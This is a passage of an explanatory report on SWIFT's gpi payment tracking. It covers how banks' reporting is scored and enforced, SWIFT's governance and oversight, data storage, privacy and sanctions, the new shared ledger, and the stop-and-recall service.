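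The 93% figure is harder to interpret because Pérez-Tasso (2025), in *CEO's annual letter to shareholders*, gave it for 2024 without defining "fully tracked". A real fall from 93% to 74% in little more than a year would have been a serious failure, but SWIFT described tracking as having "advanced significantly". The earlier figure was therefore probably based on a looser definition, perhaps one that included payments visible only as far as the last bank. Ahmed's figure is the better guide because Ahmed specifies who reported what.

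The rise from 48% to 74% suggests that the duty worked, at least in part. But more banks also joined gpi over the same period, and the two figures may not cover quite the same payments, so the duty's own effect is unknown.

### Volunteers again

For payments by consumers and small businesses, SWIFT again relied on volunteers. In September 2025 it announced that more than 30 banks from 17 countries would help it write new rules, as Treasury Management International's *Swift to Set New Rules for Retail Cross-border Payments on its Network* (2025) reported. Banks in the scheme must tell the payer the full cost in advance, deliver the whole amount, let customers track the payment and use instant settlement where it is available. The scheme restores the predictable price that SWIFT promised for gpi in 2015 and later dropped. When they announced it, SWIFT and the banks had not yet decided how to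 enforce the rules.

One reason for making tracking compulsory was a set of G20 targets. The G20 group of large economies wants payment providers to offer tracking and upfront cost information by the end of 2027, along with faster and cheaper payments.

| Date | Banks backing the scheme | Banks processing payments | Routes between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over 30 | None | None |
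| March 2026 | Over 50 | None | None |
| Mid-2026 | Over 60 | 26 | 25 |
| November 2026 | Over 100 | Over 30 | Over 40 |

In March 2026, Swift (2026) expected more than 25 banks to be live by the end of June, and the banks roughly met that target. Deutsche Bank's *Swift goes live with payments scheme to tackle cross-border payments’ last-mile challenge* (2026) describes its first live payments in mid-June, which arrived in Germany from Westpac in Australia and Itaú in Brazil. The mid-year count of active banks and routes comes from the treasury news site CTMfile, and the November figures come from Swift's *A new standard for cross-border consumer-originated payments*.

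Since the summer, about 40 more banks have pledged to take part, but only a handful have started processing payments. Pledges also outpaced use in the early days of gpi. The routes are a tiny fraction of the more than 40,000 that SWIFT serves, but they still matter because the first receiving countries included Bangladesh, China, Germany, India and Pakistan, all among the ten that receive the most remittances.

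The scheme also partly solves the problem of a final bank that does not report to the Tracker. A "gateway intermediary", a bank in or near the receiving country, takes in the payment, passes it on through the domestic system and updates the Tracker. Deutsche Bank did this for the payments from Australia and Brazil. One large bank that has accepted the rules can therefore report on payments to many smaller banks that have not, but it still needs confirmation from the domestic system or the recipient's bank that the money has arrived.

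SWIFT planned an updated rulebook for December 2026 and aims for about 300 banks and 30 receiving countries by 2027. Its network connects more than 11,500 institutions. If SWIFT wants all of them to follow the retail rules, it will probably have to make part of the voluntary scheme compulsory, as it did with gpi.

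## How is reporting enforced, and can a bank score well while reporting badly?

SWIFT can refuse a payment instruction that has no UETR, but it cannot force a bank to report what happened to the money, so it relies on scores. Each month it scores gpi members on how well they follow the gpi rulebook, and each week it scores all banks that receive customer payments on how many of those payments they have reported. A bank can score well on both and still leave payers badly informed, because SWIFT often checks only whether a report exists, not whether it is useful.

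| | gpi quality index | Universal Confirmations score |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | gpi members | All banks that receive customer payments over SWIFT |
| What SWIFT measures | Speed, traceability, fee transparency and unaltered remittance text | Share of payments reported within two business days |
| Period | One month | One week |
| Pass mark | 90% | 80% |
| Start | January 2018, after a trial period | May 2020, with the countdown to penalties from 5 September |
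| When other banks see a failure | After six failed months in a row | Since 1 June 2021, as soon as it happens |
| Penalty | Red rating | Red rating after 12 weeks, plus loss of search for Basic Tracker users |

SWIFT still uses both scores, and its presentation to users of its data products names them as measures of transparency (Swift, 2025). Its current guidance repeats the two pass marks, the two-day limit, the 12 weeks and the loss of search, but does not mention the six-month delay for gpi members. That rule and the details of how SWIFT measured gpi payments come from its Observer FAQ of early 2018, and SWIFT may have changed them since.

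### How a weak result can disappear in the average

SWIFT calculates the share of a bank's gpi payments that met each of the four gpi commitments. The bank that starts a payment gets no score for it. An intermediary gets a score on all four, and the last bank gets a score on three because it has nobody to pass the remittance text to.

SWIFT then averages the measures within each role, giving them equal weight, and combines the roles in proportion to the number of payments. Its own example is a bank that handled 300 payments as an intermediary and 500 as the last bank:

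| Role | Payments | Speed | Traceability | Fee transparency | Remittance text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary | 300 | 80% | 92% | 95% | 85% | 88.0% |
| Last bank | 500 | 90% | 92% | 95% | Not measured | 92.3% |

The index is (300 × 88.0 + 500 × 92.3) ÷ 800 = 90.7%, which is a pass. (SWIFT prints the last bank's weights as 33%, but its answer requires exact thirds.)

As an intermediary, this bank missed the deadline on 60 payments and altered the remittance text on 45, and it would have failed if scored on that role alone. Its average as an intermediary could have dropped to 86.1% and the index would still have been at least 90%.

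The result also depends on how many payments the bank handles in each role. If it had handled 500 payments as an intermediary and 300 as the last bank, with the same percentages in each role, its index would have been 89.6% and it would have failed.

The bank can find the problem itself because the Observer compares each measure in each role with the 90% mark and lists the UETRs of the payments that failed. The averaging matters more for the overall rating, which is what other banks see.

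In 2018 other banks also learned of a failure late. A bank whose index fell below 90% immediately saw its own rating turn orange, but its peers saw only green or red, and the rating turned red for them only after six consecutive failed months. A bank that repeatedly failed for five months and passed in the sixth would fail in ten months of every year and always look green to its peers. The delay presumably gave banks time to fix faulty software before their reputation suffered. A direct correspondent might have noticed sooner, since the Observer also let banks analyse how a particular counterparty handled the payments they had sent it.

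### The 80% rule and its penalty

To pass under Universal Confirmations, a bank must report on at least 80% of a week's payments within two business days of the payment date. Swift's *Universal Confirmations measurement rules* count a payment as reported if the bank says it has credited it, rejected it, put it on hold or passed it outside SWIFT. The "on hold" report was originally only a recommendation, according to Swift's March 2020 leaflet *Get ready for universal payment confirmations*, but it still counts towards the 80%.

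A bank that receives 100 payments a week can therefore leave 20 of them unreported every week and stay green. The payments that banks most often fail to report are probably those with problems, which payers most need to hear about. Software can easily report a payment that goes straight into the recipient's account, but an employee may have to enter the report by hand if the account number is wrong or the compliance staff have a question.

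If every bank did only what the rule requires, a fifth of all payments would have no report. This helps explain why about a quarter of payments had no confirmed outcome in spring 2026, when most banks could have been rated green.

A bank that falls short for one week turns orange, and it turns red if it does not recover within the next 12 weeks. SWIFT started counting on 5 September 2020, 11 weeks before reporting became compulsory, so a bank that had not prepared could turn red two weeks after the November deadline. For about six months, a red bank could lose its search function without being publicly embarrassed, because other banks could not see the scores until June 2021.

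A red-rated bank can no longer use the search function in the Basic Tracker, SWIFT's free website, to look up payments it has sent. It can still log in and report on payments it has received, which it must do to become green again. SWIFT restores the search once the bank is green.

A bank that fails to report on other banks' payments loses the ability to track its own. This penalty is easy for Swift to apply and doesn't hold up payments, but it affects banks very unequally. A bank that sends about as many payments as it receives has something to lose, while one that mainly receives remittances from workers abroad has less to lose, even though many families are waiting for its reports. A bank that never used the search loses nothing. Members of gpi have their own paid tracker, and Swift's rules list no similar penalty for them.

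A red rating also affects a bank's customers and correspondents. When a customer asks where a payment is, the bank has to send an enquiry along the chain, as it did before gpi, so the customer waits longer and the correspondents have to answer.

### Passing a measure without providing the service

Under the 2018 rules, banks could meet several gpi measures without giving customers the service promised in the rulebook. Most of these gaps came from reasonable concessions.

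The rulebook promises the recipient same-day use of the money, but SWIFT measured speed by whether the last bank had sent a status report by its deadline. The FAQ explicitly states that a report counted even if it said the bank had not yet credited the payment.

In the earlier US$10,000 example, Bank C would have passed the speed measure by reporting on Monday that it needed a document, even though it did not credit its customer until Tuesday. If SWIFT had counted only credits, C would have failed on Monday whatever it did, and would have had less reason to explain the delay.

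South Africa shows why SWIFT needed this concession. Banks there have to contact the recipient for instructions before booking any payment from abroad, and the recipient has more than ten days to reply. Without credit for interim reports, South African banks would have failed for following local practice.

SWIFT did not penalise a bank for leaving a payment at "not yet credited". The Observer stopped following a payment after ten days. If the last bank in the chain reported that status on the first day and then went silent, it would still have passed on both speed and traceability. The payment would not have counted towards the bank's fee score, because SWIFT checked fees only on completed payments. The Observer showed unconfirmed payments separately, but SWIFT left them out of the index.

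Oracle's *SWIFT gpi Confirmation Message Generation* shows that payment software can send these interim reports automatically, so a report can be true even if nobody has looked at the payment.

The last bank in a payment chain could also report a credit with a future date. SWIFT judged whether a bank had met the deadline by when the report arrived, so a bank could meet a Monday deadline by reporting on Monday that the recipient would have the money on Thursday. SWIFT planned to correct this but gave no date.

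The rulebook required intermediary banks to forward payments "immediately". SWIFT had no agreed way to measure that, so it gave them until the end of the day. An intermediary could hold a payment from nine in the morning until eleven at night and still count as compliant.

Banks chose their own cut-off times, so a bank that was slow with dollar payments could raise its score by publishing an earlier cut-off for them. The change took effect in the Observer the same day. Letting banks choose allowed those with different opening hours and currencies to join under one rulebook, whereas a single worldwide cut-off would have suited very few of them.

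When the payer and the recipient share the charges, each bank along the way is supposed to add a line to the message stating what it deducted. An intermediary passed SWIFT's check if the message it sent on had one more charge line than the message it had received, regardless of the amount in the new line.

SWIFT told banks to enter zero if their software could not fill in the real fee. This kept the rules workable for the other participants, because the list of charges still had one line for each bank, and it let banks with old software take part. But a payer who saw a zero could not tell whether the bank had charged nothing or had not disclosed its fee.

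When an intermediary falsely reported that it had deducted no charges, SWIFT could often have caught this by comparing the amounts in the intermediary's incoming and outgoing messages. It did make this comparison when the payer had agreed to cover all the charges.

An intermediary may not change the instruction about who pays the charges. When one did, SWIFT recorded the change but, for the time being, left the payment out of the score's fee measure.

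**Remittance text.** Conversely, a bank could fail this check over a change that did not matter to the customer. SWIFT required the text to stay identical, including capital letters and spaces. If an intermediary's software added a space after "invoice 1234", the payment counted as a failure, just as if the bank had deleted the invoice number. SWIFT intended to ignore spaces and capitals in a later version.

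A hypothetical example shows how these gaps could combine. A bank receives 100 payments with shared charges and holds each for three business days. On the first day it reports them all as on hold. On the third day it credits them, deducts US$15 from each and reports a fee of zero. Under the 2018 rules this bank would have scored 100% on speed, traceability and fee transparency. It would also have passed the later 80% rule, because it reported every payment as on hold within two business days. Its false fee reports would have broken the gpi rulebook, but no score would have shown it. An attentive correspondent could have noticed the slow processing in the Observer's other statistics.

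### Peer pressure, fines and exclusion

SWIFT's measurement rules mention no fines or exclusion from the network. Apart from the loss of search, SWIFT relies on banks to react to each other's scores. SWIFT's *gpi Observer Insights* says the scores help banks hold "fact-based discussions" with their correspondents and choose different routes for their payments. *Business Intelligence solutions for gpi* (Lee, 2018), a webinar for banks, also recommended using the scores to monitor counterparties and find new correspondents.

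A large bank that sends a correspondent thousands of payments a month can plausibly threaten to take them elsewhere. Such pressure suited the early gpi membership. According to Lee, only 78 banks were live in October 2018, and 49 of the top 50 had signed up. Many of these banks dealt with each other every day and had reputations to protect. A small bank that receives three foreign payments a week has much less reason to care about its rating.

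Peer pressure also works better on intermediaries than on the last bank. The sender's bank can choose another intermediary, but it has to send the money to whichever bank holds the recipient's account. Yet SWIFT most needs honest reports from the last bank, because no other bank can report when the recipient's account was credited.

SWIFT gives only banks access to the Observer. Companies that send and receive the payments cannot look up the ratings, so a recipient cannot use them to switch to a bank with a better score.

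Fines would put more pressure on the last bank, but they could lead it to report less honestly. Since SWIFT cannot verify a credit, a bank short of staff might avoid a fine by reporting the credit first and processing the payment later. The current penalty is so mild that a bank gains little by lying to avoid it.

Cutting a bank off from SWIFT for failing to confirm payments would be worse for the people the reporting rule is meant to help, because nobody could then pay that bank's customers over SWIFT.

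A recent dispute over postal addresses shows how hard it is to use a severe sanction when many banks are not ready. SWIFT planned to stop accepting payment messages with unstructured addresses in November 2026. An unstructured address is written as free text, without separate fields for details such as the town and country. Software at the sending bank would have blocked any message with such an address before it reached the network.

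In March 2026 the Payments Market Practice Group discussed the plan with SWIFT. According to the minutes (PMPG, 2026), about 65% of traffic still used unstructured addresses, and there were persistent rumours that SWIFT would postpone the deadline. SWIFT insisted that the date was firm and that it could offer no central fallback. But on 27 August it extended the deadline at the banks' request, according to Treasury Today's *Swift accepts community request to extend structured address migration* (2026).

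Blocking messages is a strong sanction against a few stragglers, but it is hardly credible against most of the traffic, because SWIFT would be stopping payments that its members and their customers need. In 2020, SWIFT made reporting compulsory on schedule, although banks had confirmed the credit for only about half of payments shortly before. It could do so partly because a bank that was not ready could still send and receive payments.

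### Have the scores changed how banks behave?

There is little evidence that giving banks data on their performance improves their reporting. Central Banking's *Data services*, an article about an award to Swift, said that better data on payment routes was encouraging banks to "up their own game". It quotes National Australia Bank and JPMorgan praising Observer Analytics, a more detailed product that shows banks how their payments travel and how they compare with their peers. JPMorgan said the tool helped it check its gpi performance against industry standards. Neither bank said that it had begun to report more payments or to report them sooner.

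The rise in confirmed payments since 2020 doesn't show whether the penalties made a difference either. If they did, reporting should have jumped in December 2020, when banks could first lose their search function, or in June 2021, when banks could first see each other's scores. The published figures are from autumn 2020 and spring 2026, which are too far apart to show a jump at either date.

The scores probably do help banks find faults they did not know about. Swift advises banks that have moved to the newer ISO 20022 payment messages to check whether any of their branches have turned orange or red. If so, it suggests that the bank may have left confirmations out of its plans for the new format, or may not have trained the staff who enter them by hand. Swift does not need to threaten a bank with either problem, only to tell it that its reports have stopped.

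Public criticism of the scoring is hard to find, probably because the banks' customers cannot see it. Customers have objected instead to what gpi promised. In 2018 EuroFinance wrote that gpi made fees clear to corporate treasurers after a payment, but that they ultimately wanted to know the cost accurately beforehand.

SWIFT has since added measures that are closer to what customers want. In April 2025 it launched a report in the Observer that measures how long payments take and how much banks deduct from them. Sending an interim status report cannot make a payment look faster on these measures, and a bank that deducts US$15 does worse than one that deducts US$5, even if both disclose the fee. SWIFT's new retail scheme promises full-value delivery, so under it a bank can no longer satisfy the rule just by filling in a charge line.

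The new report also lets a bank look up as many as ten of its least efficient payments, but the list includes only payments that the last bank has reported as credited. A payment that the last bank never confirms cannot appear, however long the recipient has been waiting.

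## Who controls the shared record, and who may see what in it?

SWIFT writes the reporting rules, runs the Tracker and scores the banks, so whoever controls SWIFT controls the record. Its member banks own it and elect its board. But it is a Belgian company with a data centre in the United States, and governments have used their power over it to make it disconnect banks and hand over payment data.

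### Why rival banks share one operator

Banks founded SWIFT in 1973 partly to avoid depending on a competitor. First National City Bank of New York, which later became Citibank, had its own protocol for payment messages. Its rivals in Europe and the United States feared that one American bank would control international payments, so they backed a jointly owned network. It began with 239 banks from 15 countries.

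The Tracker posed the same problem. A bank would be unlikely to send a competitor daily reports on its routes, delays and fees. Banks can more easily report to a cooperative in which they can all hold shares and which does not compete with them for deposits. Several rival trackers would have kept the banks from depending on one operator, but a payment could have become untraceable whenever it passed from one tracker's members to another's.

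A bank's influence over SWIFT depends on how much it uses the network. About 2,400 institutions hold shares, according to Swift's *Position Specification*, a 2025 recruitment notice for a board member. Swift reallocates the shares according to what each institution pays for network services. Until October 2026, the shares also determined how many of the 25 directors each country's banks could propose:

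| Countries, ranked by number of shares | Directors each could propose | Maximum seats |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Next 10 | 1 | 10 |
| All others | Joint candidates with other countries | 3 |

Sixteen countries could therefore fill 22 of the 25 seats. This gave the most influence to the banks that paid most of the costs, and the least to small banks in countries with little traffic. Many of these small banks had to start confirming payments in 2020 under a scheme they had not chosen to join.

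In October 2026 a smaller Supervisory Board replaced the old one. It has a chair, four independent directors and ten directors affiliated with shareholders, according to Asset Servicing Times' *Swift creates new Supervisory Board*. A separate management board, chaired by SWIFT's chief executive, supports it. According to SWIFT's *Supervisory Board Nominations*, the independent directors chair the nominations, audit, risk and technology committees.

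The biographies in Swift's *Supervisory Board* (2026) show that large banks still dominate the board. The chair comes from JPMorgan, and the shareholders' ten directors come from Bank of America, Bank of China (Hong Kong), BNP Paribas, Citi, HSBC, Mashreq, MUFG, Scotiabank, Société Générale and Standard Chartered. SWIFT planned a Swift Council to represent customers and shareholders so that the board could focus on supervising the company. Unless the council can block decisions, representation on it will give a small bank less influence than a board seat would.

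### Contracts and central banks

SWIFT's rules bind banks by contract. Every SWIFT user accepts its general terms and conditions, which include its data policies, and gpi members also accept the gpi rulebook. The people who send and receive the money have no contract with SWIFT. If a bank falsely reports that it has credited a customer's account, the customer normally has to complain to the bank, not SWIFT.

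Central banks oversee SWIFT because so many financial institutions depend on it. The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight because SWIFT is based in Belgium. It works with the European Central Bank and the central banks of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Financial Forum's *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)*, an article by the Belgian bank's head of Swift oversight, describes how they divide the work. A technical group examines SWIFT's systems, a senior group sets the strategy, and an executive group takes the conclusions to SWIFT's board and management. A wider forum includes other central banks, chosen partly by their countries' share of SWIFT traffic.

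SWIFT's overseers have five formal expectations, covering risk management, information security, reliability, technology planning and communication with users. None of these concerns whether banks' reports are true, although the overseers can raise other subjects. A central bank might therefore be satisfied that the Tracker is secure and always available even if some of the confirmations in it are false.

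For more than 25 years, the central banks could only try to persuade SWIFT to meet their expectations. In *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2024), Koen Van den Heuvel, a Belgian member of parliament, proposed giving those expectations legal force. He argued that voluntary oversight had reached its limits for some market infrastructures. The central banks had last revised their standards for SWIFT in 2005, and its technology and the political climate had changed since.

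Parliament passed the law in April 2025. According to the committee report, *Verslag van de eerste lezing* (Vermeersch and Piedboeuf, 2025), it sets a threshold for the number of transactions a messaging company handles, which only SWIFT was expected to exceed. The bill also let the National Bank of Belgium demand any SWIFT data it considered relevant to oversight. Because oversight concerns SWIFT's operations, the bank may rarely need to look at individual payments, but this description of the power does not exclude them.

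The two-tier board also results from this law. In *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report*, Versluys (2025) expected the National Bank of Belgium to designate SWIFT as a systemic provider in 2026, after which all the new requirements would apply.

The new arrangement may create a conflict of interest. Burkhard Balz, a member of the Supervisory Board, was still on the executive board of Germany's Bundesbank when SWIFT published his biography in June 2026. Anyone who held both posts would be helping to run SWIFT while also helping to run the Bundesbank, which is one of its overseers.

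### The power to disconnect a bank

Governments have repeatedly used SWIFT to isolate a country's banks. In early 2012 the American advocacy group United Against Nuclear Iran campaigned for SWIFT to cut off Iran. That February the US Senate Banking Committee voted unanimously for sanctions against SWIFT if it did not do so. In March, after EU governments agreed, SWIFT disconnected the Iranian banks under EU sanctions.

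Most of these banks returned in February 2016, when the nuclear agreement with Iran lifted sanctions. In November 2018 SWIFT suspended some of them again, after the United States had left the agreement and reimposed its sanctions. The EU still supported the agreement, so SWIFT, a European cooperative, had in effect followed American policy against the wishes of European governments.

SWIFT has turned down some requests from politicians and campaigners to disconnect banks. In 2014 it refused to bar Russian banks over the conflict in Ukraine, and it rejected a campaign to exclude Israeli banks. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States agreed to remove several Russian banks. Some EU governments had hesitated, partly because European lenders held most of the nearly US$30 billion that foreign banks had at stake in Russia.

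SWIFT can reasonably claim to be neutral in that it waits for governments to act, but this does not make the network neutral for the banks that use it. If a few governments can compel SWIFT, they can cut off a bank anywhere in the world without the consent of that bank's government. Supporters of sanctions consider this a strength, because one decision achieves what would otherwise require thousands of banks to cooperate.

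A bank disconnected from SWIFT also drops out of the Tracker, since it can no longer exchange payment messages or submit reports over the network. Its customers may still receive money by other routes, but the sender's bank may not be able to track those payments.

The threat of exclusion also encourages countries to build alternatives. Russia's central bank developed the messaging system SPFS as a backup, and China sponsors CIPS for payments in its own currency. When a payment travels entirely outside SWIFT, the Tracker has no record of it. The banks accepted a single operator partly to get a complete record, but the political power that comes with having one operator gives some countries a reason to leave.

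### What each bank in the chain can see

In the earlier example, Bank A sent US$10,000 through Bank B to Bank C. The payment instruction gave B and C the names of the payer and the recipient, which they needed to process and screen the payment. C could also see B's US$20 fee, because B had to list it in the instruction.

The Tracker sends information in the opposite direction. The banks in a serial payment already had the customers' names, so gpi mainly added a view of what the later banks were doing, such as C waiting for a document and charging a US$15 fee.

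How much a bank sees also depends on whether it pays for gpi:

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| gpi member | Status, route, deductions and exchange rates |
| Bank with only the free Basic Tracker | Status, but not the route through intermediaries |
| Payer or recipient | Only what their own bank shows them |

Swift tells software developers that a gpi bank can check payments it has sent, payments in progress and payments it has received. The bank's software can retrieve a single payment or all those within a chosen period. The developer page does not list what each role can see, and Swift refers users to the gpi Service Description for the details of tracking. It is therefore unclear from the public descriptions whether B can see as much of C's report as A can. This is commercially sensitive because B may compete with C for business.

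### What SWIFT stores, and where

Swift defines traffic data as the information in a message's header or trailer, and message data as the message's contents. In an MT 103, the UETR is traffic data because it is in the header, while the amount, the customers' names and the text explaining the payment are message data.

To provide tracking, SWIFT has to read part of a payment message's contents as well as its header. With only the header, the Tracker could follow the UETR from bank to bank, but it could not show that US$10,000 had become US$9,980.

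The Data Retrieval Policy governs when SWIFT may retrieve, use or disclose either kind of data, whether on its own initiative or at the request of customers or third parties. SWIFT says it shares customers' data with a third party only if the customers have authorised this or the law compels it.

Payment messages contain personal data, so EU data protection law also applies. SWIFT and the banks are joint controllers, meaning they share legal responsibility for how they use the data. SWIFT's Personal Data Protection Policy, which explicitly covers gpi tracking, divides the duties between them. The banks must inform their own customers and handle requests to see or correct data. SWIFT must report breaches to the Belgian authority and to the banks where the law requires it, and must have a legal basis for moving data between its centres.

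SWIFT justifies this division by saying that it has no relationship with the banks' customers and cannot search its message data for a particular person. The arrangement is practical, but it makes it hard for people to find out everything the record contains about them. If Mr Small asks his London bank, the bank can look up what it holds and what SWIFT lets it see, but not the other data SWIFT holds.

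Some SWIFT services keep message data for 124 days so that banks can retrieve their own messages after a disaster or during a dispute. This copy can be valuable because malware on a bank's own computers cannot delete it. In 2016, thieves stole US$81 million from Bangladesh's central bank using malware that deleted records of the transfers and altered the bank's printed confirmations.

SWIFT keeps some information for longer than 124 days. According to its 2018 FAQ, the Observer showed members statistics for the current and previous year, so information that SWIFT derived from payments could outlast the messages.

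SWIFT stores messages in three centres, in the Netherlands, Switzerland and the US state of Virginia, and divides its customers into two zones. Banks in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland belong to the European zone, and American banks to the Trans-Atlantic zone. SWIFT assigns banks elsewhere to one of the two, taking their preference into account. Messages sent within the European zone stay in the Netherlands and Switzerland. SWIFT stores messages sent between the zones in both the Netherlands and Virginia, with a backup in Switzerland.

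The cover payment from Mr Big in Brussels to Mr Small in London shows how easily personal data can leave Europe. The Brussels bank's MT 103 to London stays within the European zone. But because the payment is in dollars, the bank also sends a cover message to New York. That message includes the customers' names and other details, and SWIFT stores a copy of it in a data centre in Virginia.

### Checking a text without keeping it

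Intermediaries must pass on the remittance text unaltered, and SWIFT checks this without adding the text to its scoring records. According to its FAQ, SWIFT compares a hash of the text that an intermediary received with a hash of the text that the intermediary sent. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, and with a good method two different texts almost never share one.

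A toy version multiplies the standard computer code (ASCII) for each character by the character's position in the text, adds up the results and keeps the last three digits.

| Remittance text | Sum | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| invoice 1234 | 5,331 | 331 |
| invoice 1234, with a space added at the end | 5,747 | 747 |
| Invoice 1234 | 5,299 | 299 |
| invoice 1243 | 5,330 | 330 |

If the intermediary received the first text, the text it sends must also hash to 331. All three altered versions fail this check. A hash does not reveal how two texts differ, so the comparison cannot show that the extra space is harmless and the wrong invoice number is harmful. In this example, the harmful change even produces the hash closest to 331.

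This is why one added space counted as an alteration in 2018. SWIFT planned to ignore spaces and capitals later, which would require removing those differences from both texts before hashing them.

Hashing protects long and unusual texts better than short and predictable ones. Nobody can calculate a text from a well-made hash, but someone who knows the method can hash guesses until one matches. A computer could try all 10,000 possible four-digit invoice numbers almost instantly. Mixing in a secret key before hashing would prevent outsiders from doing this, but the FAQ does not mention one.

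Some of SWIFT's messaging services keep whole payment messages, including the remittance information, for 124 days. The FAQ's statement that SWIFT does not store remittance information can therefore be true only of the scoring system.

### Payment data and terrorism investigations

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began to obtain SWIFT data for its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. At the time, SWIFT's American data centre also held copies of messages between European banks, so the Treasury could subpoena records of payments made entirely within Europe.

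*The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Los Angeles Times* revealed the programme on 23 June 2006. In September the Belgian government declared that SWIFT had broken Belgian and European privacy law. SWIFT disputed such findings and argued that it had to obey valid subpoenas. Canada's privacy regulator concluded in 2007 that SWIFT had complied with Canadian law.

SWIFT says that the Treasury may use the data only to fight terrorism, that its searches must be targeted and that auditors check the programme. A company with a data centre in Virginia probably could not have ignored an American subpoena. But the arrangement stayed secret for almost five years, so the banks' customers had no chance to object.

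SWIFT cannot search its messages for a particular person, so even if the Treasury's searches are targeted, SWIFT presumably has to give it larger sets of messages to search. Most of the people in those messages are probably not suspected of anything.

SWIFT's board approved a new design in October 2007, and the Swiss centre opened in 2009. Once messages within Europe no longer went to Virginia, the United States needed European cooperation to obtain them. The EU's governments signed an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before a new treaty gave the European Parliament a say in such agreements. Parliament rejected it in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196.

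The two sides reached a revised agreement later in 2010. SWIFT now supplies data from its European centres only after Europol, the EU's police agency, has verified each request. But in March 2011 a report on the first checks found that American requests had been too vague to judge, and Europeans still could not exercise their right to find out whether US authorities had accessed their data.

The Europol check applies to data from SWIFT's European centres. The Treasury can still subpoena data held in Virginia. Moving the European messages therefore gave Mr Big and Mr Small some protection for a payment in euros, but much less for one in dollars.

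US intelligence agencies may also have collected payment data without SWIFT's help. In 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency had read "SWIFT printer traffic from numerous banks". After investigating SWIFT for six months, the Belgian and Dutch data protection authorities announced in May 2014 that they had found no indication of unlawful access to its message data. Both accounts could be true, because the printers belonged to the banks rather than to SWIFT.

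The UETR has made stored messages more useful to anyone who obtains them. Investigators once had to match different references to reconstruct a payment, but can now find its messages by searching for its UETR. This helps them trace terrorist funding, and works equally well for tracing anyone else's payments.

### Statistics about accounts

SWIFT also reuses payment data for its own services. It compiles personal data from payment messages into what it calls pseudonymised account statistics, in which a code replaces details such as the account number. It uses these statistics to detect anomalies and make payments more efficient. EU law still treats them as personal data if someone can link them back to a person.

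Suppose a company that pays a supplier every month receives an email with new bank details. The company's bank sees a valid account number and has no obvious reason to stop the payment. SWIFT, which carries messages for many banks, might notice that the new account has never received a business payment from abroad, which no single bank could easily see. A warning before the money leaves would be much more useful than an accurate record of where it went.

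The objection is that the banks' customers supplied their details to make a payment, not to help SWIFT build a history of their accounts. Even with codes in place of account numbers, SWIFT has to recognise when two messages concern the same account. It can therefore organise its data around individual accounts, although it says it cannot search for a named person. A mistaken warning could also delay an innocent person's payment, and that person would have to resolve the problem through a bank that may not know what the warning was based on.

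Fraud prevention is a much better reason to reuse the data than, for example, selling customer profiles. But the statistics and the US Treasury's programme both show how a record kept for one purpose can come to be used for others. Once SWIFT had the data in one place, each new use required only a new rule or a legal order, and the banks did not have to collect anything more.

### A shared ledger as an alternative

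SWIFT is adding another kind of shared record, a blockchain-based ledger for cross-border payments. It declared the ledger ready for use in July 2026, and 17 banks were preparing live pilot transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Swift Cuts Ribbon on Blockchain-Based Cross-Border Payments Ledger* (2026). The ledger supports payments with tokenised deposits, which are digital tokens representing money a customer holds at a bank. Each bank issues the tokens on its own ledger, and SWIFT's shared ledger coordinates the transfers between banks.

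The Tracker only describes entries that banks make in their own books. A shared ledger can tie the record more closely to the payment, because the banks use the ledger to carry out the transfer. A bank would then be less likely to forget a report or send it late.

In SWIFT's version, the banks can move customers' money at night and at weekends, but they complete final settlement afterwards through existing systems. If a customer receives money on Saturday and the banks settle on Monday, one bank may have to trust the other for two days. The shared record would be up to date, but it would not prove that the banks had settled.

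Control of the ledger depends largely on who validates new entries. If SWIFT does this alone, banks have to trust it much as they do with the Tracker. If the participating banks also validate entries, SWIFT would find it harder to alter the record unnoticed. Even then, someone has to decide who may join. A government that can order SWIFT to disconnect a bank from its messaging network could presumably order it to exclude that bank from the ledger.

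SWIFT's business chief, Thierry Chilosi, said the ledger could also be a foundation for "agentic commerce", in which AI agents buy and pay on people's behalf. Asset Servicing Times reported in October that the new Supervisory Board would shape the ledger's future. The large banks that dominate that board will therefore strongly influence the rules for this record too.

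## Can a payment be stopped once it can be seen?

A bank that can see where a payment is can send a stop request directly to the bank holding it. Gpi members have done this since November 2018 through the stop and recall service. While the bank holding the payment decides how to respond, SWIFT's network blocks the payment from going further. The block works only if the payment still has another bank to reach. Once the payment reaches the recipient's bank, that bank has to stop it. After the recipient has the money, the sender's bank can only ask for it back.

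### Chasing a payment from bank to bank

Before stop and recall, a cancellation request followed the payment along the chain. Bank A asked Bank B, whose staff opened a case and checked whether B had already sent the money on. If it had, B forwarded the request to Bank C, whose staff did the same. The request tended to fall behind because people handled it, while software usually handled the payment. Swift admitted in July 2018 that most requests failed to catch the payment before the recipient had the money.

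### How stop and recall works

Bank A now sends its request to the Tracker, which uses the UETR to identify the bank that has the payment. A can send the request as an MT 192 message, through the programming interface or on the Tracker's website. According to Oracle's *MT n92 / gSRP Request Message Generation*, the message contains the Tracker's address, the service code 002, the UETR of the payment and a separate reference for the request. A also gives a reason from a standard list, such as a duplicate payment, a wrong amount or fraud.

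The Tracker validates the cancellation request, adds the payment's unique reference (UETR) to a cancellation list and sends the request to the gpi bank that has the payment or, according to the Tracker's records, last had it. If that bank then tries to forward the payment over SWIFT, the network rejects the message with a code showing that another gpi member has requested cancellation.

The bank has three possible answers, for which Oracle lists the codes:

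| Code | Answer | Effect on the block |
|---|---|---|
| CNCL | Cancelled | Ends, and the bank returns the money |
| PDCR | Pending | Continues |
| RJCR | Rejected | Ends, and the bank may send the payment on |

The block therefore lasts from when the Tracker validates the request until the bank gives a final answer. Under the 2018 rules, the bank had to reply on the same business day if the request arrived before its cut-off time, but it could reply "pending". It then had ten calendar days to decide.

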